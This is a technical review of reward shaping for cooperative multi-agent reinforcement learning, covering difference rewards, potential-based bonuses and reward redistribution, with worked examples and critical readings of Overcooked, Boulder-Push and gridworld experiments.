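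Rewarding everyone with the team's total gives C the right incentive and can also help agents reach the better equilibrium. In the two-agent game, an agent that adds its partner's payoff to its own gets 2 from a joint heavy push. Comparing all four outcomes shows that it should push the heavy box whenever p is above 0.2, instead of 0.4. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) proves for two-player stag hunts that changing even one agent's reward in this way can make the good outcome more likely. In larger games with neural-network learners, the changed agent's own payoff could also increase.

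The team's total reward is a noisy measure of what each agent contributes. If A and B push together only half the time, C receives 2.4 on some steps and 0.4 on others for the same action, moving its small box. With a hundred agents, the effect of one agent's action on the total may be too small to detect.

### Difference rewards

A difference reward removes most of that noise by giving each agent its contribution, defined as

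difference reward for agent i = team reward − team reward without agent i

If A and B move the heavy box and C moves the small one, the team earns 2.4. Without C it would have earned 2, so C receives 0.4. Without A, B could not have moved the heavy box and the team would have earned only 0.4, so A receives 2, and so does B. The three rewards add up to 4.4, more than the team earned, because A and B are both needed to move the heavy box and each receives its full value. If C helps them with the heavy box instead, any two of the three could have moved it, so all three receive zero.

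Difference rewards don't make the first joint push easier to find. An agent that pushes the heavy box alone contributes nothing, so it receives no reward, just as it would under a sparse team reward.

*Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) combines difference rewards with potentials in two ways. Counterfactual as Potential (CaP) keeps the team reward and sets agent i's potential to the reward the team would have received without agent i. Difference Rewards incorporating Potential-Based Reward Shaping (DRiP) starts from the difference reward and adds a bonus based on a hand-written potential.

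To compare them, suppose no box moved at the last step, the team earns 2.4 at this one, and the designer's potential rises from 0.1 to 0.2 for each agent as it reaches its box. At γ = 0.99, this rise gives a bonus of 0.098.

| Reward at this step | A, at the heavy box | C, at the small box |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Difference reward | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| CaP | 2.4 + 0.99 × 0.4 = 2.80 | 2.4 + 0.99 × 2 = 4.38 |
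| DRiP | 2.0 + 0.098 = 2.10 | 0.4 + 0.098 = 0.50 |

Although A contributed more, CaP gives C a larger bonus because the team would have done well without C. C loses the extra reward when the other agents stop earning rewards or the episode ends. The bonuses cancel, as they do for any potential, so CaP preserves the equilibria of the team reward. DRiP preserves the equilibria of the difference reward, which may differ from those of the team reward.

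Researchers disagree somewhat about how far difference rewards can be trusted. Devlin and colleagues warned that difference rewards must change the equilibria in some tasks, since they are not potential-based. Mannion, Duggan and Howley (2017), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Reward Transformations in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, proved that difference rewards never change the order of an agent's rewards within a given state. The subtracted term describes the team without the agent, so the agent's action cannot affect it. In C's case, the team reward and the difference reward are both exactly 0.4 higher for the small box.

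The two positions are compatible, because an action can affect the subtracted term at later steps. Suppose a crate blocks the way to the heavy box, and C can either clear it or move a small box. If C clears the crate, A and B go on to earn 2. But by then they no longer need C, so the team reward without C is also 2 and C's difference reward is zero. Moving the small box would have given it 0.4, so the difference reward favors the small box even though the team reward favors clearing the crate. Replaying the whole episode without C would give it the correct credit, but that requires simulating what the others would have done. Mannion and colleagues' proof therefore resolves the question for tasks that last one step, like the one in their experiment, but Devlin and colleagues' warning still applies to longer ones.

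### What the combinations achieved

In Devlin and colleagues' first test, 100 agents chose among five sections of a beach. A section with x people is worth x·e^(−x/7), which is highest at seven people. The best arrangement puts seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth, for a team reward of about 10.3. If the agents spread out evenly, 20 to a section, the team earns about 5.7. Each agent's local reward is then 1.15, which doesn't reflect that its presence lowers the team's reward. Its difference reward is −0.11, because its section would be worth more without it.

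When the agents made one choice per episode, difference rewards led to better results than the team reward, which led to better results than local rewards. DRiP did best and converged 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone. However, its potential assigned each agent to a section by number, in an arrangement close to the best one, so it already contained most of the solution. Adding the same potential to the team reward gave better results than CaP in the one-step version. It did much worse when episodes lasted five steps, and CaP outperformed it. A potential that drew agents towards slightly overcrowded sections lowered the final result for both DRiP and the team reward.

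The second test used four agents on a grid with four points of interest near the corners. One point, chosen at random for each run, was worth five times as much as the others. The potential rose with distance from the centre, where the agents started. On a 100×100 grid, adding it to difference rewards improved the result by 196%. This improvement looks larger because the baseline was weak. Difference rewards alone did worse there than local rewards, which were already informative because the agents had plenty of room and seldom got in each other's way.

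CaP beat the plain team reward in both tests, and the only task knowledge it needs is a way to calculate the team's reward with one agent missing. Devlin and colleagues recommend CaP when the guarantee matters and DRiP when performance matters more. Combining the two usually did worse than difference rewards alone, because both carry the same information.

Mannion and colleagues' experiment, a beach task with two competing objectives, again shows that results depend heavily on the choice of potential. With the team reward alone, the average score was 2.16, against a maximum of 3.35. Adding a potential that favoured the middle section raised the average to 2.85, but adding one that favoured spreading out lowered it to 1.97. Agents trained with difference rewards found 16 of the 19 best possible trade-offs over 50 runs, while those trained with the other methods found none.

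A newer method, *MARS-RA* (2026), turns estimates of each agent's contribution into potentials that change during training. The paper cites Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 proof for changing potentials, which is sufficient support for the method. It also cites Harutyunyan and colleagues' claim, since refuted, that any bonus can be converted into potential-based form.

### Dividing up the team's reward

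Some methods add no knowledge of the task at all and instead divide the reward that the team has already earned. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, train a neural network to share out the reward for a whole episode, first among its steps and then among the agents at each step:

agent's reward at a step = agent's share of the step × step's share of the episode × episode reward

Suppose an episode earns a reward of 1, and the network assigns 40% of it to the first step and 60% to the second. If agent A gets three quarters of the first step's reward and half of the second's, it receives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Agent B receives the other 0.4.

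Kapoor and colleagues claim that these rewards are equivalent to potential-based shaping and therefore preserve the optimal policies. Their proof defines A's potential at each step as the total that A has received so far, so each reward is the difference between two potentials. But any sequence of rewards can be written this way, so by this definition even the bonus that led a team to push a box back and forth forever would count as potential-based.

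The guarantee requires the final potential to be zero, or at least the same whatever the agents do. Here, A's final potential is 0.6, its whole share. That share depends on the reward earned in the episode and on how the network divided it, and A's behaviour affects both.

Suppose A has another plan that lowers the team's reward from 1 to 0.9 but makes A more prominent, so that its share rises from 60% to 80%. A would then receive 0.72 instead of 0.6. The formula in the paper adds the shares to the original reward, but A still gets more from the worse plan, with a total of 1.62 instead of 1.6. If A's share were the same under every plan, its reward would be a fixed multiple of the team's and the optimal policies wouldn't change. But the network is designed to make the share depend on what A does.

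The paper's second claim, that each agent's policy changes in the same direction as it would under the original reward, has the same gap. It relies on A's share being a constant that scales the update, but the share is 0.6 in some episodes and 0.8 in others. *Agent-Time Attention for Sparse Rewards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (She, Gupta and Kochenderfer) had already given a simple example in which agents that receive their own shares have different incentives from agents that all receive the total.

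The experimental results do not depend on the proof. On three football tasks and three combat scenarios, agents trained with TAR² earned more reward than agents trained with the other methods of dividing it. In football, they also matched or beat agents that received detailed rewards at every step. Kapoor and colleagues give good evidence that the method helps agents learn, but no valid guarantee of what agents will learn if they train for long enough.

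*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) divides a reward in a way that does preserve the guarantee. It trains an agent to hold conversations, with a single reward at the end of each. After each turn, a potential estimates how well the conversation is going. The method sets this potential to zero before the first turn and after the last. Suppose the potential is 0.3 after the first turn and 0.7 after the second, and the third turn ends the conversation. If the conversation earns 1, the three turns receive 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If it earns nothing, they receive 0.3, 0.4 and −0.7. In both cases the total equals the original reward, so an agent can't gain by looking successful along the way.

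## How much do intermediate rewards help in experiments on cooperative tasks?

A controlled test of a bonus means training the same agents on the same task with and without it. Many experiments on cooperative tasks don't include this comparison, because the experimenters treat the bonus as part of the environment and compare algorithms instead. The most useful comparisons come from Overcooked, a two-agent cooking game that has become a standard test of cooperation.

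### Overcooked and its bonuses

Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. At each step a cook can move one cell, stand still or interact with the object in front of it, and the two cannot occupy the same cell. To make onion soup, they put three onions in a pot one at a time, wait 20 steps while the soup cooks, fetch a plate, fill it from the pot and carry it to the serving counter. The team receives a task reward of 20 for each soup it serves and none for anything else.

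In Overcooked-AI, one soup takes nine interactions: picking up three onions, putting each in the pot, taking a plate, filling it and serving. With only the task reward, the cooks get no signal until they serve the soup. The public code therefore adds bonuses of +3 for each ingredient put in a pot, +3 for taking a plate and +5 for taking the soup out of the pot. A cook can get the first bonus after two interactions.

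The bonuses for a three-ingredient soup add up to 17, and the task reward is 20. The bonuses make up 46% of the shaped reward, compared with about a quarter for a perfect Boulder-Push team on the 8×8 grid, so they are not small. Whether they change the best policy depends on whether the cooks can collect them without serving soup.

The rules of the game prevent most ways of collecting the same reward repeatedly without making progress. A full pot takes no more onions, and onions leave a pot only as finished soup, so a cook cannot put the same onion in twice. The rules don't stop a cook from taking a plate, putting it down and taking another. To prevent cooks from collecting rewards this way, the code gives the +3 for taking a plate only if no plate is lying on a counter and the cooks are holding fewer plates than there are non-empty pots.

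The cooks could still keep making soups and leave them on the counters. Suppose it takes t steps to make a soup and lift it out of the pot, and k more to serve it. Cooks who serve earn a reward of 37 every t + k steps, while those who don't earn 17 every t steps. Not serving earns more reward only if k is more than about 1.2 times t. In the standard kitchens, serving takes far less time than cooking, and the counters would soon fill up with unserved soups. So the bonuses should rarely change the best policy, despite their size.

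### The same training with and without the bonus

In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) tested intermediate rewards in five kitchens with two existing methods, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) and Maximum Entropy Population (MEP). Both methods start from a pool of partners with varied habits, such as a cook that avoids picking up plates, and then train one new cook to work with all of them. The new cook trained for 10 million steps, either with the task reward alone or with an added bonus that shrank during training.

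The researchers repeated each run with three seeds and tested the trained cooks with 10 new partners, or 15 in the kitchen with several recipes. The table gives the average return per episode and the standard deviation across seeds. The test return counts only the task reward, so a return of 20 means one soup.

| Kitchen | HSP, no bonus | HSP, bonus | MEP, no bonus | MEP, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
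| Coordination Ring | 10.2 ± 10.1 | 41.1 ± 10.0 | 4.6 ± 1.4 | 40.3 ± 3.5 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | −1.9 ± 1.7 | 29.4 ± 3.8 | 5.6 ± 10.6 | 16.6 ± 1.2 |
| Counter Circuit | 8.3 ± 4.6 | 21.4 ± 1.7 | 2.4 ± 0.8 | 1.9 ± 0.4 |
| Bothway Coordination | 41.8 ± 37.0 | 55.0 ± 3.6 | 13.1 ± 3.7 | 22.8 ± 5.6 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 130.9 ± 5.2 | 134.0 ± 2.2 | 133.5 ± 3.8 | 127.4 ± 5.7 |

Averaged over the five kitchens, the bonus raises HSP's return from 38 to 56 and MEP's from 32 to 42. (The paper's own averages for the runs without a bonus are slightly higher, at 39 and 34.) The effect varies by kitchen. In Coordination Ring, a narrow loop where the cooks constantly get in each other's way, the bonus raises the team's output from at most half a soup per episode to two. In Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has a separate workspace and can make soup alone, the bonus makes no clear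 difference.

Four of the ten comparisons show a clear gain from the bonus (HSP in the first three kitchens and MEP in Coordination Ring). Three show no gain, including MEP in Counter Circuit, where the new cook fails with or without the bonus. In the other three, the average is higher with the bonus, but three seeds are too few to be confident that the bonus helped.

HSP's mean score in Bothway Coordination was 42 with a standard deviation of 37, which is roughly what two runs at 63 and one at zero would produce. If that is what happened, the successful runs without the bonus did at least as well as those with it, and the bonus mainly prevented a complete failure.

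The negative return in the several-recipe kitchen is possible because a soup that matches no recipe reduces the team's reward by 10. Cooks trained with the bonus did much better on the task itself, even though the bonus may have made some of these soups worth serving. If the usual amounts applied there, a soup of three tomatoes would earn 17 in bonuses and lose 10, for a net gain of 7. A soup of three ingredients with at least one onion would still earn 37.

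This experiment probably understates how hard Overcooked is without a bonus, because the new cook trained with partners that already knew how to play. The cooks share the reward, so a beginner could earn some of it by handing over an onion or keeping out of the way. HSP also gives the partners their habits by rewarding or penalising events such as picking up an onion, so even the runs without a bonus relied indirectly on intermediate rewards.

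The same reservation applies to Wang and colleagues' own method, CooT, which averaged 69 across the five kitchens. They point out that CooT uses only the sparse reward, whereas HSP and MEP had the bonus. But CooT learns by imitating agents already trained to play well with particular partners, so it doesn't need to find rare successes by exploring. Its score is therefore not evidence that agents that do explore can learn without a bonus.

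### Two beginners without a bonus

The 2025 benchmark by Papadopoulos and colleagues tested 11 algorithms on Overcooked with only the sparse reward. Both cooks learned from scratch, so neither had the help of a trained partner. They trained for 40 million steps in Cramped Room, a small kitchen without obstacles, and for 100 million in the other two kitchens. A return of 280 means 14 soups in an episode.

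| Algorithm | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAA2C | 287 | 488 | 0.1 |
| MAPPO | 280 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| EOI | 280 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| CDS | 187 | 70 | 0 |
| QPLEX | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| QMIX | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| HAPPO | 0 | 160 | 0 |
| COMA, MAT-DEC, MASER, EMC | 0.2 or less | 0.1 or less | 0.1 or less |

(The benchmark has no result for EMC in the last two kitchens.)

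A bonus is not always necessary. Three algorithms learned Cramped Room about equally well without one, and MAA2C also learned Asymmetric Advantages. None of them learned Coordination Ring, even with ten times as many steps as Wang and colleagues used.

Most of the intermediate scores seem to be averages of successful runs and runs that scored zero. QMIX's 300 has a spread of exactly 300, which one run at 600 and one at zero would give. QPLEX's 87 has a spread of 123, which fits one run at 260 and two at zero. The paper reports five seeds per average, but these figures look like averages of two or three. Either way, a cook that discovers how to make soup tends to become good at it, while one that doesn't stays at zero, as one would expect if the main difficulty is the first success.

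Experienced partners also seem to help in Asymmetric Advantages. MAPPO scored 0.3 there after 100 million steps, while HSP and MEP, which train the new cook with a version of the same PPO algorithm, scored above 130 without a bonus after 10 million. The two papers use different code, settings and episode lengths, so the partners may not explain the whole gap, but those differences alone probably don't account for a factor of several hundred.

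Papadopoulos and colleagues' software has an option for shaped rewards in Overcooked, but none of their benchmark runs used it. The results therefore show which kitchens are hard without a bonus, but not how many of the failures a bonus would have prevented.

### Forced Coordination

In the Forced Coordination kitchen, neither cook can make soup alone. A counter divides the room, with the onions and plates on one side and the pots and serving counter on the other. One cook has to put each onion on the dividing counter for the other to pick up.

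Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, found that their software was discarding the Overcooked bonuses and passing on only the soup reward. They report that ordinary PPO cannot learn Forced Coordination within a million steps with only the soup reward. They restored the bonuses at half strength and used them in every run they published, so they support this claim only with a remark in an appendix, which doesn't give scores or the number of seeds.

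The shaped runs are more informative but discouraging. The researchers compared five versions of the learning rule, each with 25 seeds and a million steps. With ordinary PPO, only four of the 25 runs passed the researchers' threshold for having learned anything. The median final return was zero for all five versions. The test may partly explain these results, because each agent always took its most probable action. The researchers acknowledge that this underestimates what the agents can do.

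Even the low scores may overstate how well the agents did, because the returns appear to include the bonuses. With bonuses at half strength, putting an onion in the pot earns one cook 1.5, or 0.75 averaged over the two, and three onions earn an average of 2.25. The best runs of the two weakest versions ended at exactly 0.75 and 2.25, so the agents had probably put one and three onions in a pot, respectively, and never served a soup. By the same arithmetic, a complete soup is worth 14.25, so the agents in the best run overall, which scored 117, served about eight.

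Who receives the bonus may explain why it helped so little. In these runs, each cook received the bonuses for its own actions, and the two split the 20 for a soup. Under the default rules, the bonuses for one soup then divide as follows:

- The cook beside the pots gets 1.5 for each of three onions and 2.5 for taking out the soup, a total of 7.
- The cook beside the onions gets 1.5 for taking a plate.

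The second cook gets no reward for passing an onion across, even though the other cook can't earn a bonus until it does. Its first reward for supplying onions comes when the team serves a soup, just as it would without shaping. Sharing the bonuses equally would reward it when the first onion reached the pot. The researchers did not test equal sharing, so this explanation is a guess.

### Tuning and computing time

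The same settings may not suit training with and without the bonus equally well. Wang and colleagues took their settings for HSP and MEP from earlier software in which the bonus was standard. A learner with only the sparse reward might need more random exploration, or larger batches of experience so that each contains a soup. Using settings chosen for shaped training probably exaggerates the gain from the bonus, but nobody has measured by how much.

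Papadopoulos and colleagues used default or previously published settings and did little tuning of their own. Better settings might remove some of the zeros in their table, but poor settings are less likely to explain why all 11 algorithms failed in Coordination Ring.

An experiment with a fixed training budget also can't show whether a bonus speeds up learning or makes it possible at all. The Pacman agent without a bonus, for example, seemed unable to learn at first but later almost caught up. None of the Overcooked comparisons continues the runs without a bonus until they succeed, so none can measure how many times faster agents learn with one. For Coordination Ring, the 100-million-step benchmark suggests that two untrained agents could take a very long time to succeed without a bonus.

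The number of training steps is also a poor guide to computing time. MAA2C took an average of 19 hours to train on Overcooked, while EMC, which adds its own exploration reward, took more than 13 days and learned nothing in Cramped Room. A hand-written bonus adds almost no computing time, so it is worth trying before a more elaborate exploration method when a designer knows the task well enough to write one.

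### A potential-based bonus with buttons and doors

The bonuses in Overcooked are simply rewards for certain events. Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2026) tested a bonus in the form of a change in potential in *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents move around a grid of rooms, and each must visit certain numbered tokens, often in a given order. A door opens only while an agent stands on the matching button, so an agent may have to interrupt its own task to let another through.

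The team earns a reward of 1 only when every agent has finished its errand. In one example, two agents must reach four tokens in the right order before the team earns this reward. The designers gave each agent a potential of 1 if its own errand is complete and 0 otherwise. An agent therefore receives a bonus of γ, almost as much as the task reward, when it finishes its errand, but nothing for reaching individual tokens.

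The researchers varied three things: the bonus, how the agents track their progress, and whether they start with a pretrained representation of the errands. They trained every combination with five seeds each, in two kinds of layout with two or four agents. Because the other two features vary independently, the comparison isolates the effect of the bonus better than a single before-and-after test would.

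Without the bonus, no version learned more than a poor solution in any of the four layouts. With it, the best versions completed 86% and 87% of the team's tasks in the two-agent layouts, and 74% in one of the four-agent layouts. These figures exclude the bonus, so the agents could not have raised them by collecting bonuses and ignoring the team.

However, the bonus alone was not enough. In the two-agent layouts, even agents with the bonus succeeded less than half the time when they had to remember which tokens they had already visited, instead of receiving an updated description of what was left to do. With four agents, the pretrained representation also raised success substantially, from 57% to 74% in one layout.

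Yalcinkaya and colleagues state that the bonus preserves the optimal policy, citing Devlin and Kudenko's proof. However, the formula in their paper does not reset an agent's potential to zero when the episode ends. Unless the code does, each agent keeps its credit for finishing its own errand even if the team fails.

Suppose agent A can either finish its own errand at once, after which B succeeds with probability 0.3, or first hold a door for B, after which both finish with probability 0.6 and otherwise neither does. Under the task reward, holding the door is better, by 0.6 to 0.3. But if A keeps its credit for the errand, then without discounting, finishing the errand at once is worth 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 and holding the door is worth 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so A should finish its errand first.

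The trained agents still learned to help each other. In one recorded episode, two agents held a door open for each other so that they could enter a room together. In another, an agent with no task of its own stood on a button so that its partner could take a shorter route. Any distortion was evidently too weak to prevent cooperation in those cases, but the team's best policy might still score higher than the one the agents learned.

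### Boulder-Push on larger grids

In Boulder-Push, agents almost never earn the bonus by accident. Schäfer and colleagues trained teams for 20 million steps on the 12×12 and 20×20 grids, with a bonus of +0.1 for every joint push throughout. Some teams started from scratch. Others had already trained for 5 million steps on the 8×8 grid, and some of those also had a task embedding, a learned summary of the task, to help them adapt.

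The returns below are the sum of both agents' rewards, including the bonus. The estimate for a perfect team ignores discounting and assumes that the distance to the goal is drawn in the same way on the larger grids as on the 8×8 grid.

| Grid | From scratch | After training on 8×8 | Same, with the best embedding | Perfect team (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12×12 | 0.69 | 1.24 | 2.32 | 3.10 |
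| 20×20 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 3.90 |

On the 20×20 grid, most of the teams that started from scratch never learned to push. A joint push adds 0.2 to the combined return, so their score, which rounds to 0.00, means less than one push in 40 episodes. The scores are interquartile means over five seeds, which leave out the highest and lowest results, so a single successful run might not show up.

This is unsurprising given the distances. Two randomly chosen cells are about 13 steps apart on average on a 20×20 grid, compared with eight on the 12×12 grid and five on the 8×8. An episode lasts 50 moves, and an agent moving at random typically ends it only about seven cells from where it started. Its window covers at most a fifth of the 20×20 grid, so it often can't see the box, and the bonus doesn't help it reach the box.

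Agents that had practised on the small grid already knew how to approach a box and push it. Their better scores suggest that the networks can learn the 20×20 task, and that agents trained only on the large grid lacked a first push. The practised agents also had 5 million extra training steps, but these were on the small grid, and 20 million steps on the large grid alone had achieved nothing. A designer could start with small grids, or add a potential that rises as the agents approach the positions behind the box.

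None of these teams trained without the +0.1 bonus, so the table does not measure what the bonus contributes. On the 20×20 grid, removing it would probably have made little difference, because a team that almost never pushes almost always receives zero reward with or without the bonus.

The 12×12 grid results don't show whether the bonus helped. The teams might have scored 0.69 only because of it, or they might have found the goal without it. The results also don't show how often the teams completed the task, because the score combines the rewards for pushing and finishing. To answer both questions, someone would have to train the same teams without the +0.1 bonus and record how often the box reaches its goal.

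## What unintended behaviour have bonuses and penalties produced in cooperative training?

Schäfer and colleagues kept the +0.1 bonus throughout Boulder-Push, but in some of their test tasks they added a penalty of 0.01 for an agent that tries to push the box when its partner does not join in. The rest of the task stays the same, so the results show the penalty's effect.

### The penalty for pushing alone

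Pushing together is still by far the best policy, because the penalty reduces an agent's return by only about as much as one step of delay.

The table gives the sum of both agents' returns after 20 million steps on each test task. All teams except those in the first column had already trained for 5 million steps on the 8×8 grid without the penalty. The last three columns are for teams that also had a task embedding.

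| Test task | From scratch | Pre-trained | Own embedding | Central embedding | Mixed embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8, penalty | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 12×12, no penalty | 0.69 | 1.24 | 2.04 | 2.07 | 2.32 |
| 12×12, penalty | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the 12×12 grid, a penalty of one hundredth of the goal reward reduced every kind of team from some success to none. On the 8×8 grid, the pre-trained teams had already learned the task and did well at first, but they became more and more cautious and stopped pushing.

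The arithmetic of a single push explains why the untrained teams failed. Suppose an agent is in one of the two places behind the box and its partner joins the push with probability q. On immediate reward alone, pushing earns an average of

0.1q − 0.01(1 − q)

which is positive only when q is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the partner is in the other place and moves at random, q is 1/4 and pushing pays. But an untrained partner is usually somewhere else. If it is in the right place a fraction f of the time, q is f/4, so pushing pays only when f is above 4/11, or about 36%. An agent that wanders at random over an 8×8 grid is in any particular cell about one step in 64, so each push loses an average of nearly 0.01.

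Without the penalty, the same push earns a tiny average reward of 0.0004, but a failed push doesn't reduce the agents' reward. They therefore have no reason to avoid the box and can keep pushing until they happen to do it together. With the penalty, they learn to avoid the box long before that happens.

The threshold of 1/11 explains the pre-trained teams less well. With three pushes to go, the rest of the episode is worth about 1.28 to each agent in a competent team. A failed push brings a penalty of 0.01 and one step of delay, which together reduce the return by only about 0.023, so such a team has good reason to keep trying. One possible explanation is that when one agent pushes a little less often, more of its partner's pushes fail, and the partner becomes more cautious too. Schäfer and colleagues did not test this, but they did rule out one simple cause by reducing the training term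 that encourages random actions. The agents still gave up in the same way.

A potential-based bonus could not have caused this failure, because it depends only on the states before and after a step. An agent whose push fails stays where it is, just as it would if it walked into a wall, so no potential on states can penalize the failed push more than walking into the wall. If failed pushes do matter, for example because they wear out a robot's motors, the penalty belongs in the task reward, and a potential-based bonus would leave it unchanged. A potential that rises as the agents approach their places could still help by raising f.

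### Getting agents to push anyway

The task embeddings kept some teams from failing on the 8×8 grid. Each team trains a network to summarise what has happened so far, so that a second network can predict the next observations and rewards from the summary. The summary therefore has to include whether failed pushes are penalised, and the agents receive this summary as an extra input. Schäfer and colleagues think this lets agents make fewer failed pushes without giving up pushing altogether.

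This worked when each agent built a summary from its own experience and when training mixed those separate summaries, but not when all agents shared one central summary. Teams with a central summary may have failed because they had learned less before they met the penalty. Even the successful teams earned only a third of the 2.70 a perfect team would earn.

The problem is harder for larger teams. The table assumes that every agent is already in place and that an agent's partners all move at random.

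| Agents | Chance that all partners join | Average reward for pushing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | +0.018 |
| 3 | 1/16 | −0.003 |
| 4 | 1/64 | −0.008 |

With three or more agents, an untrained agent does better not to push even when everyone is standing in the right place.

EMAX, the exploration method in Schäfer and colleagues' 2023 paper on ensembles, keeps the penalty and changes how agents explore. Each agent has five separate estimates of an action's value instead of one. During training, it picks the action with the highest score, where

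score = average of the estimates + β × their standard deviation

and β sets how much weight disagreement gets. The estimates soon agree about walking across an empty floor, because the result doesn't depend on anyone else. They continue to disagree about pushing, because a push sometimes earns 0.1 and sometimes loses 0.01.

Suppose four of the estimates for pushing are −0.01 and the fifth is 0.03. The average is −0.002, so an ordinary learner would step aside, which is worth 0. The standard deviation is 0.016, so with β = 0.3 the score for pushing is about 0.003, and the agent pushes.

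The researchers tested EMAX on Boulder-Push with two to four agents and the 0.01 penalty. In one four-agent task, none of the eight algorithms without EMAX earned any positive reward, but two of the three with EMAX solved it. Across 21 tasks in four environments, EMAX raised the final returns of the three algorithms it extended by an average of 60%, 47% and 538%. The last figure is so large partly because QMIX without EMAX earned nothing in several tasks.

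EMAX also averages the five estimates when it updates them and takes a majority vote when it tests the agents. The experiments that separate the effects of these parts used other environments, so they don't show how much of the Boulder-Push result came from exploration. Training with five estimates took nearly twice as long.

Christianos and colleagues used a penalty of 0.1, ten times as large, which raises the threshold from 1/11 to 1/2. In their algorithm, Pareto-AC, each agent judges its own actions as if its partner will always make the best possible reply, which amounts to setting q to 1. The agents kept pushing through the first half of training despite negative returns, and they ended with higher returns than agents trained with any of the other algorithms.

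Two ordinary algorithms, VDN and QMIX, also learned to finish the task, although their agents still made mistakes that reduced their reward. Yet teams that Schäfer and colleagues trained with a different algorithm failed with a penalty of only 0.01. The tasks were not identical, but the contrast suggests that the algorithm matters at least as much as the size of the penalty.

The same paper tested a foraging game in which two agents must pick up food together. They earn 1 if they succeed, and both lose 0.6 if only one tries. An attempt is worthwhile only if the partner joins in more than 37.5% of the time. Only Pareto-AC and an extension of it achieved returns well above zero.

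### Partners with different habits

Bonuses can also teach teammates habits that fail with new partners. Suppose a cook in Overcooked earns a large bonus for putting onions in the pot and nothing for fetching plates. It may learn to leave the plates to its partner, which works well if they trained together. If it is then paired with a cook from another team who has the same habit, both carry onions and neither fetches a plate.

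Some researchers use this effect deliberately. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) introduced Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which produced the varied partners in the earlier Overcooked comparison. One of its cooks may gain 5 for picking up an onion, while another loses 5. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) trains one policy that takes the reward weights for potting onions, plating and delivering as inputs, so a human partner can encourage or discourage each task by changing its weight.

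*Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (Powell, Yu and Tokekar, 2026) studied what happens when partners have trained with unknown bonuses. It used three Overcooked kitchens and six bonuses, each with a weight from 0 to 10. Three bonuses rewarded putting an ingredient in a pot, picking up a dish and picking up soup. The other three rewarded being close to the dish dispenser, a pot or the soup.

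For each of ten sets of weights, the researchers trained a varied group of cooks and one more cook that learned to work with all of them. These ten additional cooks voted on each action as a committee. The researchers then paired the committee with cooks trained separately on randomly chosen weights.

They chose the ten sets of weights in four ways: at random, by asking a language model, by spreading them evenly over the possible range, and by training a small network to predict which weights would work well. The table gives the average task reward, without bonuses.

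| Cooks trained on | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights, one cook | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| One set of weights, committee of ten | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ten sets, random | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ten sets, language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Ten sets, predicted to work well | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Ten sets, evenly spread | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |

Voting alone raised the score by 59% to 227% over a single cook, even when all ten cooks had trained on the same weights, so the fair comparison is between committees. Evenly spread weights added another 62% to 95%, and randomly chosen weights added 27% to 51%. Cooks trained with a variety of bonuses therefore cope better with partners whose bonuses they don't know.

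Part of the gain may come from large weights producing better cooks, rather than from variety, because the prediction network tended to select large weights, with an average of 7.0 out of 10. This is less likely for the evenly spread weights, which averaged 4.8.

Powell and colleagues did not test the cooks with partners trained separately on the same weights, so the experiment also doesn't measure how much harm comes from giving partners different bonuses. Partners trained separately on the same weights often fail together too. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), ten cooks trained separately under identical conditions in the Counter Circuit kitchen. Each did well with a copy of itself, but most mixed pairs did badly or failed completely. In two easier kitchens, Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, mixed pairs did almost as well as matched ones. Training on additional game states prevented the complete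 failures in Counter Circuit without any change to the rewards.

Potential-based bonuses would not solve this problem. They leave every equilibrium in place, and two teams with different potentials can settle on different equilibria. Each team may then play an optimal joint policy and still be unable to work with the other.

### Bonuses for getting closer

Perhaps the most obvious bonus is one for being near the goal. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, showed how it can trap a learner without changing the optimum. In their experiments, a single agent received 1 if it ended the episode at the goal and minus its remaining distance otherwise, so reaching the goal was still the best outcome.

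In a maze where the agent had to move away from the goal before reaching it, PPO failed in all five runs. The agent learned to go to a dead end near the goal and stay there. Any small change to its route left it further from the goal and lowered its reward.

A second task had no walls. The agent moved around a 13×13 grid and switched pixels on or off to copy a pattern, with a reward based on the number of wrong pixels. If the pattern has ten pixels on, an agent that switches on a pixel at random is wrong 94% of the time, so it soon learns not to touch any. Agents trained with this distance reward made no progress, and in a similar building task in *Minecraft* they stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. As with the Boulder-Push penalty, the necessary action usually fails when an untrained agent tries it, so the agent stops trying.

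Trott and colleagues' solution, Sibling Rivalry, runs two attempts from the same start towards the same goal. If an attempt fails, its reward is

its distance from the other attempt's end point − its distance from the goal

with a maximum of zero. Suppose one attempt ends in a dead end two units from the goal. If the other ends there too, it gets 0 − 2 = −2. If it ends five units from the goal but four from the dead end, it gets 4 − 5 = −1. The agent now does better to explore elsewhere, whereas the plain distance reward would have given −2 for the dead end and −5 for leaving it.

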